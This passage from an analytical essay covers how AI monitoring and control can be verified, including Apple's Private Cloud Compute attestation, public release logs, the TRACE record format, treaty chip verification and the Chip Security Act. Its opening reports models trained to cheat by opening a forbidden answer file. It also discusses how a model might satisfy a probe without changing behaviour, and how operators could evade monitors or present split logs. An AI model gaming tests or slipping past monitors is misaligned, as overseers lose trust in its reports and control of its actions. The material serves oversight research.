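Some researchers think training on a monitor's signal can work. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire announced a method that uses probes to reward a model for solving a task in the right way. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes a test in which models were given a file of answers to math puzzles and told not to open it. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, and Goodfire says its method sharply reduces such cheating. The company has tried the method only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest ones. A larger model might have more ways to satisfy a probe without changing what it does, so OpenAI's caution seems right until someone tests the method at that scale.

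A start-up report cannot show whether a developer trained a model against its monitor, because the model and monitor files have approved hashes either way. A signed training record could show this if it identified the program that computed the rewards. The clinic's supplier could cause the same problem more slowly by retraining the model several times and keeping whichever version the filter flags least. The supplier should keep a second filter that is not used to train the model or choose between versions, and use it to estimate how often the model still goes wrong.

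### Rules at the core, learned monitors above

Because of all these difficulties, it makes sense to build the verified core from simple rules. The clinic's action gate can follow a rule such as "move an appointment only for the sender", which a proof can cover for every possible request. A learned monitor can then add restrictions:

allowed = (the rules permit it) AND (the monitor's score is below the threshold)

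The monitor cannot authorise anything that the rules forbid, so its errors cannot make the system less safe than the rules alone. If it wrongly gives everything a low score, the rules still apply, and if it flags everything, the service stops. The supplier can limit the remaining damage with another rule, such as allowing no more than 20 letters to leave in an hour unless a person agrees.

OpenAI's Control Room roughly follows this design. The learned monitors sit outside it and, as Raj describes, send it requests to stop jobs. Engineers can improve the monitors every week without changing the part that enforces the stops.

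The main objection to rules is that many harms depend on meaning. A rule that holds back every letter that names a medicine would stop "We have passed your question about ibuprofen to the doctor" and pass "It is fine to take twice as many until we see you." *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* (2025) says that rule-based filters take little compute but are not accurate enough to identify harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that detectors built from individual units inside a model generally recognised harmful text better than keyword searches did, and that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

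The objection is right about free text but weak against rules for actions, because a program can check the sender, date and time of an appointment request exactly. The clinic therefore needs learned monitors mainly because its model writes freely. It could rely on them less if the model chose among forty approved letters and filled in only the date, the time and the doctor's name. A rule could then check every letter completely. Patients with unusual questions would have to wait for the receptionist, and the clinic would have to decide whether better-written replies are worth using a monitor that sometimes misses problems.

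## Who checks the evidence: public logs, clients and outside inspectors

Even an accurate report makes no difference if the health network connects the calendar without reading the report. The ninth premise is therefore that a person or program checks the evidence and can withhold something, such as the connection, if the check fails. The checker needs a list of approved values and must compare every report with it.

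### Four possible checkers

| Checker | At the clinic | What it can withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clinic's staff | Permission to start the model | They want the service running, and may be the people under suspicion |
| User's device | A patient's phone | The patient's letter | Its software comes from a company the patient has to trust |
| Independent auditor | A firm that visits once a year | A favourable opinion | It sees only a sample, and the operator usually pays for it |
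| Regulator or treaty partner | The health network | The calendar, a licence or a supply of chips | It needs access that the operator may resist giving |

An operator's own check, such as OpenAI's Control Room, is good at catching accidents. Such a check would have prevented the forty unfiltered replies after the power cut, but it can't reassure anyone who suspects the operator.

Users have a stronger motive to check, but few patients would compute a hash from a filter's source code themselves, as Jin and colleagues' Telegram demonstration required. The program they write their letters in has to do it for them.

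An auditor can find things that no hash reveals, such as a device fitted to the memory slots, but only on the machines the auditor inspects. Suppose 10 of the health network's 1,000 clinics run unfiltered servers and an auditor inspects 50 clinics at random. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 40 percent.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, is the most developed system in which users' devices check the evidence. It handles AI requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. The server has to read a request to answer it, so end-to-end encryption between users can't hide the request from the server's owner. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers, called nodes, that are meant to keep requests secret even from Apple's own staff.

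1. Before a node enters service, Apple photographs its components in high resolution, seals the case and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the node again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the node's keys, which depend on a secret in the Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor inside the main chip.
2. The node starts with secure boot. The Secure Enclave loads a list of permitted code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular node, and nobody can change the list while the node runs. Integrity protection also covers the model's files.
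3. A phone with a request asks for available nodes. The load balancer, which distributes the work, offers a small subset without knowing who is asking.
4. The phone checks the nodes' certificates and compares their signed measurements with a public log of software releases.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass can read it.
6. A node answers and deletes the request.

The refusal in step 5 is automatic and applies to every request. If a technician installed software that is not in the log, phones would not give that node a usable key.

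Administrators also cannot log in to a node. It has no remote shell, debugging tools or general logging, and only the kinds of measurements Apple specified in advance can leave it. The clinic's supplier could adopt similar restrictions, since the maintenance account was the easiest way around the action gate.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get physical access to a node, a threat that Intel and AMD leave out of scope for their products. It relies on the inspections to make such attacks expensive and on anonymity to make them less useful. Requests don't identify the user, and another company's relay hides the phone's network address, so someone who has broken into one node can't direct a particular person's requests to it.

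Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run the node software in a virtual machine, inspect each release and check the public log. Apple has also published the source code of some security components. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, and up to $100,000 for showing that a node can execute unattested code.

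Apple also commissioned an independent examination of the process that certifies nodes. The auditor judged the controls effective for the year to April 2026. Those controls include comparing each node's measurements with the log before issuing its certificate, so the audit is evidence about which machines and software are in service. The auditor gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI services, and did not examine physical security at three outside companies whose data centres Apple uses.

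The main weakness is that Apple makes the chip, signs the node's software, publishes the log and writes the phone software that checks it. The arrangement protects users well against a dishonest technician, but less well against Apple, which could also change the phone's software. The main restraint on Apple is that researchers can inspect what it publishes and might notice a harmful change.

PCC has also become more complicated. The contents list of Apple's updated security guide, which ConductAtlas captured, includes settings that can change while a node is running, and agents that call tools and keep limited information between requests. Nodes can also check other nodes for the phone, so the phone then relies on one node's software to reject another.

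### A flaw in approved software

A researcher at the security company Sentry used Apple's research environment to find a flaw in the program that prepares a node during start-up. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker could write files with full administrative rights before the node's normal services started. The researcher used the flaw to send operating data, including data about inference, to an outside server.

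According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network. The record, published on May 18, 2026, lists no known exploitation and gives a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and paid the researcher $150,000.

The flaw affected all earlier releases. Nodes running them could have had valid signatures and measurements that matched the log, so phones would have accepted them. Attestation correctly identified the software, but the software itself was faulty. Outsiders found the fault because Apple let them test the software.

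The severity score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. That fits PCC's purpose, but a health network would worry more about integrity, because anyone who can write files as an administrator during start-up might be able to change a filter's settings before the first letter arrives. The network would also need a way to withdraw approval from old releases, because a permanent log keeps the faulty ones as well as the repaired ones.

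### The extension to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new nodes combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can also inspect the layer beneath the protected virtual machines.

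Apple keeps its own ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Apple can add entries, but nobody can remove them without detection. For any component that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google therefore could not break the chain of trust (InfoQ, 2026).

The ledger may be more useful than the second root, since a second root alone did not prevent the use of a borrowed GPU report in the TEE.fail experiments. A ledger lets the verifier reject chips that are not in the fleet. If it also records which parts belong together, the verifier can detect a genuine GPU report that came from the wrong server. Neither measure would reliably stop someone who can open a listed server and work on all its chips.

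The extension also means that Apple approves the software while Google runs the machines, whereas Apple does both in its own data centres. This is closer to the relationship between the health network and the clinic. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the first requests on Google's machines may have had fewer of them.

### What carries over from privacy to monitoring

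Apple designed PCC to protect privacy, and none of its five core requirements is to monitor what the model writes. The same machinery could still enforce such monitoring. If the logged release contained the clinic's filter and sent every reply through it, a phone that accepted only that release would send requests only to servers that run the filter. Signed model files, a fixed list of permitted code and the absence of an administrator's login would help as they do now. Anonymous routing would help too, because a dishonest operator couldn't send a particular patient's letters to an unfiltered machine.

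However, some of the privacy rules make monitoring harder. PCC deletes each request after answering it, so a filter that followed the same rule could block a suspicious letter but could not show it to the receptionist. Anonymity would also hide that one account had tried 500 versions of a forbidden question. The supplier could compromise by having the measured software encrypt flagged letters for one named reviewer and delete everything else. The flagging rule would be part of the logged release, so outsiders could check how much private data it exposes.

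A user's device is also the wrong checker if the monitor is meant to restrain the user. Patients want the clinic's filter to work, but someone seeking help with a cyberattack would willingly use a server without one. For that kind of monitor, someone other than the user must be able to withhold approval, such as the key broker that releases the weights or a regulator that licenses the service.

### Who decides what is approved

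Whoever has the authority to approve a component provides its reference values. In PCC, that is Apple alone, including on Google's machines. On the clinic's server, the chipmaker would provide the values for its firmware, the Linux distributor those for the kernel, and the supplier those for the filter, the model and their settings.

A supplier that sets its own reference values is approving its own work. The health network could require two signatures on each new value, one from the supplier and one from the laboratory that ran the trial letters. For ordinary code with a repeatable build process, the laboratory could compile the published source itself and confirm that the result has the same hash. It can't do this for the model's weights without repeating the training, so it has to test the file it receives.

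Even if two parties must sign every build, both could still approve a special build for one target, perhaps because somebody has bribed or ordered them to. For example, they could sign a filter that copies one patient's letters to a third party and runs only on that patient's server, and the signatures would be valid. A public log makes this harder because the checker refuses any unlisted build, so the special build has to appear where everyone can see it.

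Such a log is usually a hash tree like the one for checking large weights files. Suppose it has four entries and its root is R₄. After four more releases, the new root is:

R₈ = H(R₄ || H(H(h₅ || h₆) || H(h₇ || h₈)))

Anyone who saved R₄ needs only the hash of the new half of the tree to confirm that the first four entries are still there. If the log's operator has since removed or altered the third entry, hashing these two values together no longer gives R₈.

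An operator might respond by keeping two logs, one for the target and one for everybody else, each of which would pass this test. Apple prohibits the website certificate logs that its devices accept from presenting conflicting views to different parties. To catch a violation, people have to compare the signed roots they received. If the target's phone holds one signed root for eight entries and a researcher holds a different signed root for the same number, the two signatures together prove the deception to anyone. Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine by signing each new root, if phones reject any root without enough witness signatures.

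Checking releases through a log is also slow. Apple logs a release's measurements before phones will trust it, but may take up to 90 days to publish the software. Until then, outsiders can see that the release exists but can't examine it. The prospect of later inspection is a reasonable deterrent for a company that cares about its reputation, but the inspection comes too late to guarantee anything about the first letter. The health network should therefore also require the laboratory's signature before it accepts a new release.

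### TRACE, a proposed common record

A health network that deals with many suppliers would receive evidence in many formats. On August 25, OPAQUE (2026), the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, announced a possible common format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence). A TRACE record lists the software that ran, the policies that governed it, the kinds of data it handled and the tools an agent used. The format combines existing standards for attestation, software origin and program identification so that one record can move between cloud providers.

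The specification's founding collaborators are AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. OPAQUE has contributed it to the Linux Foundation, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work. The chipmakers and OPAQUE all sell products that would produce such records. OPAQUE reports more than 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the figure does not show how many services depend on it.

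The clinic's record might show that version 4 of the filter ran with its approved threshold and that the action gate handled 30 requests. Unlike a start-up report, this record covers events during the day. But the measured software writes the entries, so a bug in it could produce a signed record of a policy that it never enforced. TRACE also leaves others to decide which policies are good enough and who should refuse a bad record. If OpenAI had produced such records in July, they could have shown that its monitor was missing from the evaluations, provided that somebody had required a monitor and read the records.

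### What a treaty would ask of chips

Governments that agreed to limit AI would face the same problem as the health network, but would trust each other much less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers rules for AI development and deployment on thousands of high-end chips, and proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, such as secure boot, which restricts them to approved system software; the paper treats disabling it as tampering. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

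The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance in this way, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested against attack. Governments therefore could not yet rely on existing chips to enforce a treaty. The paper also calls for safeguards against abuse and concentration of power.

Using several layers is meant to reduce the chance that a violation goes undetected. If the six layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it 1 time in 64. If a government could silence its own staff, only the three technical layers would remain, and the chance would rise to 1 in 8.

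A treaty partner should probably trust built-in chip features less than any other layer. A state has unlimited time alone with its own machines, and attacks on the memory of current servers need only cheap equipment. Chinese inspectors also have little reason to accept a signing key that an American company put in a chip, and American inspectors would doubt a Chinese one. Separate devices are easier to agree on because both sides can help build and examine them. The parties would still have to agree on reference values without revealing their models to each other, perhaps through a protocol like Attestable Audits.

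### US chip legislation

The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, is the closest thing to a legal requirement for such features, but it was not law as of December 4, 2026. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law.

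The act mainly concerns where chips are. The May 2025 version, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. A June 2026 amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) allowed a year and broadened the requirement to a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Eastland describes the measure now heading for the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

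Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible ways to track chips: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. A signal's reply time shows how far a chip could be from a server, because data in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip returns a signed reply to the server's random number within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. They could still defeat the test by extracting the chip's key and answering from a computer near the server.

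The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use, and that the technology cannot be proven at global scale before any deployment. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. On November 30 NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. The announcement largely settles whether tracking is possible, but it doesn't show how well tracking resists a determined smuggler.

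A chip's location does not show whether a monitor is running on it. The 2025 text called for a study, within a year, of "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing. If the department found them appropriate, it had up to two more years to require them, so a mandate could have taken three years from enactment. The text also allowed the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. A verifier with access to that record could notice a report from a chip that was supposed to be in another country.

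### Power over vendors, secrets and owners

Hardware verification gives a few companies a lot of influence. If Intel, AMD or NVIDIA leaked a signing key, withdrew an attestation service or declined to fix a flaw, it would affect every checker that relied on that company's chips. A second root of trust and open designs such as Caliptra reduce the damage one vendor can do, but the clinic still has few GPUs to choose from.

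Apple can publish its node software because the software's security should not depend on hiding it, but a supplier may want to keep a learned filter secret. The supplier can record the filter's hash in a log without publishing the file. After an accident, an auditor can ask for the file that matches the logged hash, so the supplier can't claim that a better version had been running.

The most serious objection is that a chip able to prove what it is running can also block software its owner wants to run. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act provided for a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and a government could later apply such a method to other owners' chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the required mechanisms could also create vulnerabilities in American chips and the systems that depend on them. For example, an attacker who took over a remote shutdown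 feature could disable chips in hospitals as easily as smuggled ones.

Supporters can reply that verification does not require control over the owner. The health network can refuse to connect its calendar to an unapproved server, but the clinic's owner can still run any software on that server, as long as they don't pass it off as approved. To preserve this freedom, a chip should report what it loads and let owners install their own keys, and any refusal should come from the service they want to use. This answer works for the clinic, but it is weaker if every useful service demands the same approved software, as Sadeghi and Stüble feared for Linux users in 2004. It also fails for a treaty that bans certain computations, because the treaty's purpose is to stop the owner from running them.

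Governments can also pressure whoever signs the software. In March 2025, Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* described a complaint that the group, Liberty and two other claimants had filed against the British government's power to issue secret orders to companies such as Apple. A similar order could require a supplier to sign a weakened filter and keep it secret. A public log with independent witnesses would make this hard to do to one clinic unnoticed, because the new build would have to appear in the log. But the log could not stop a government from ordering the same change for every clinic, or from ordering the checkers to accept unlisted builds.
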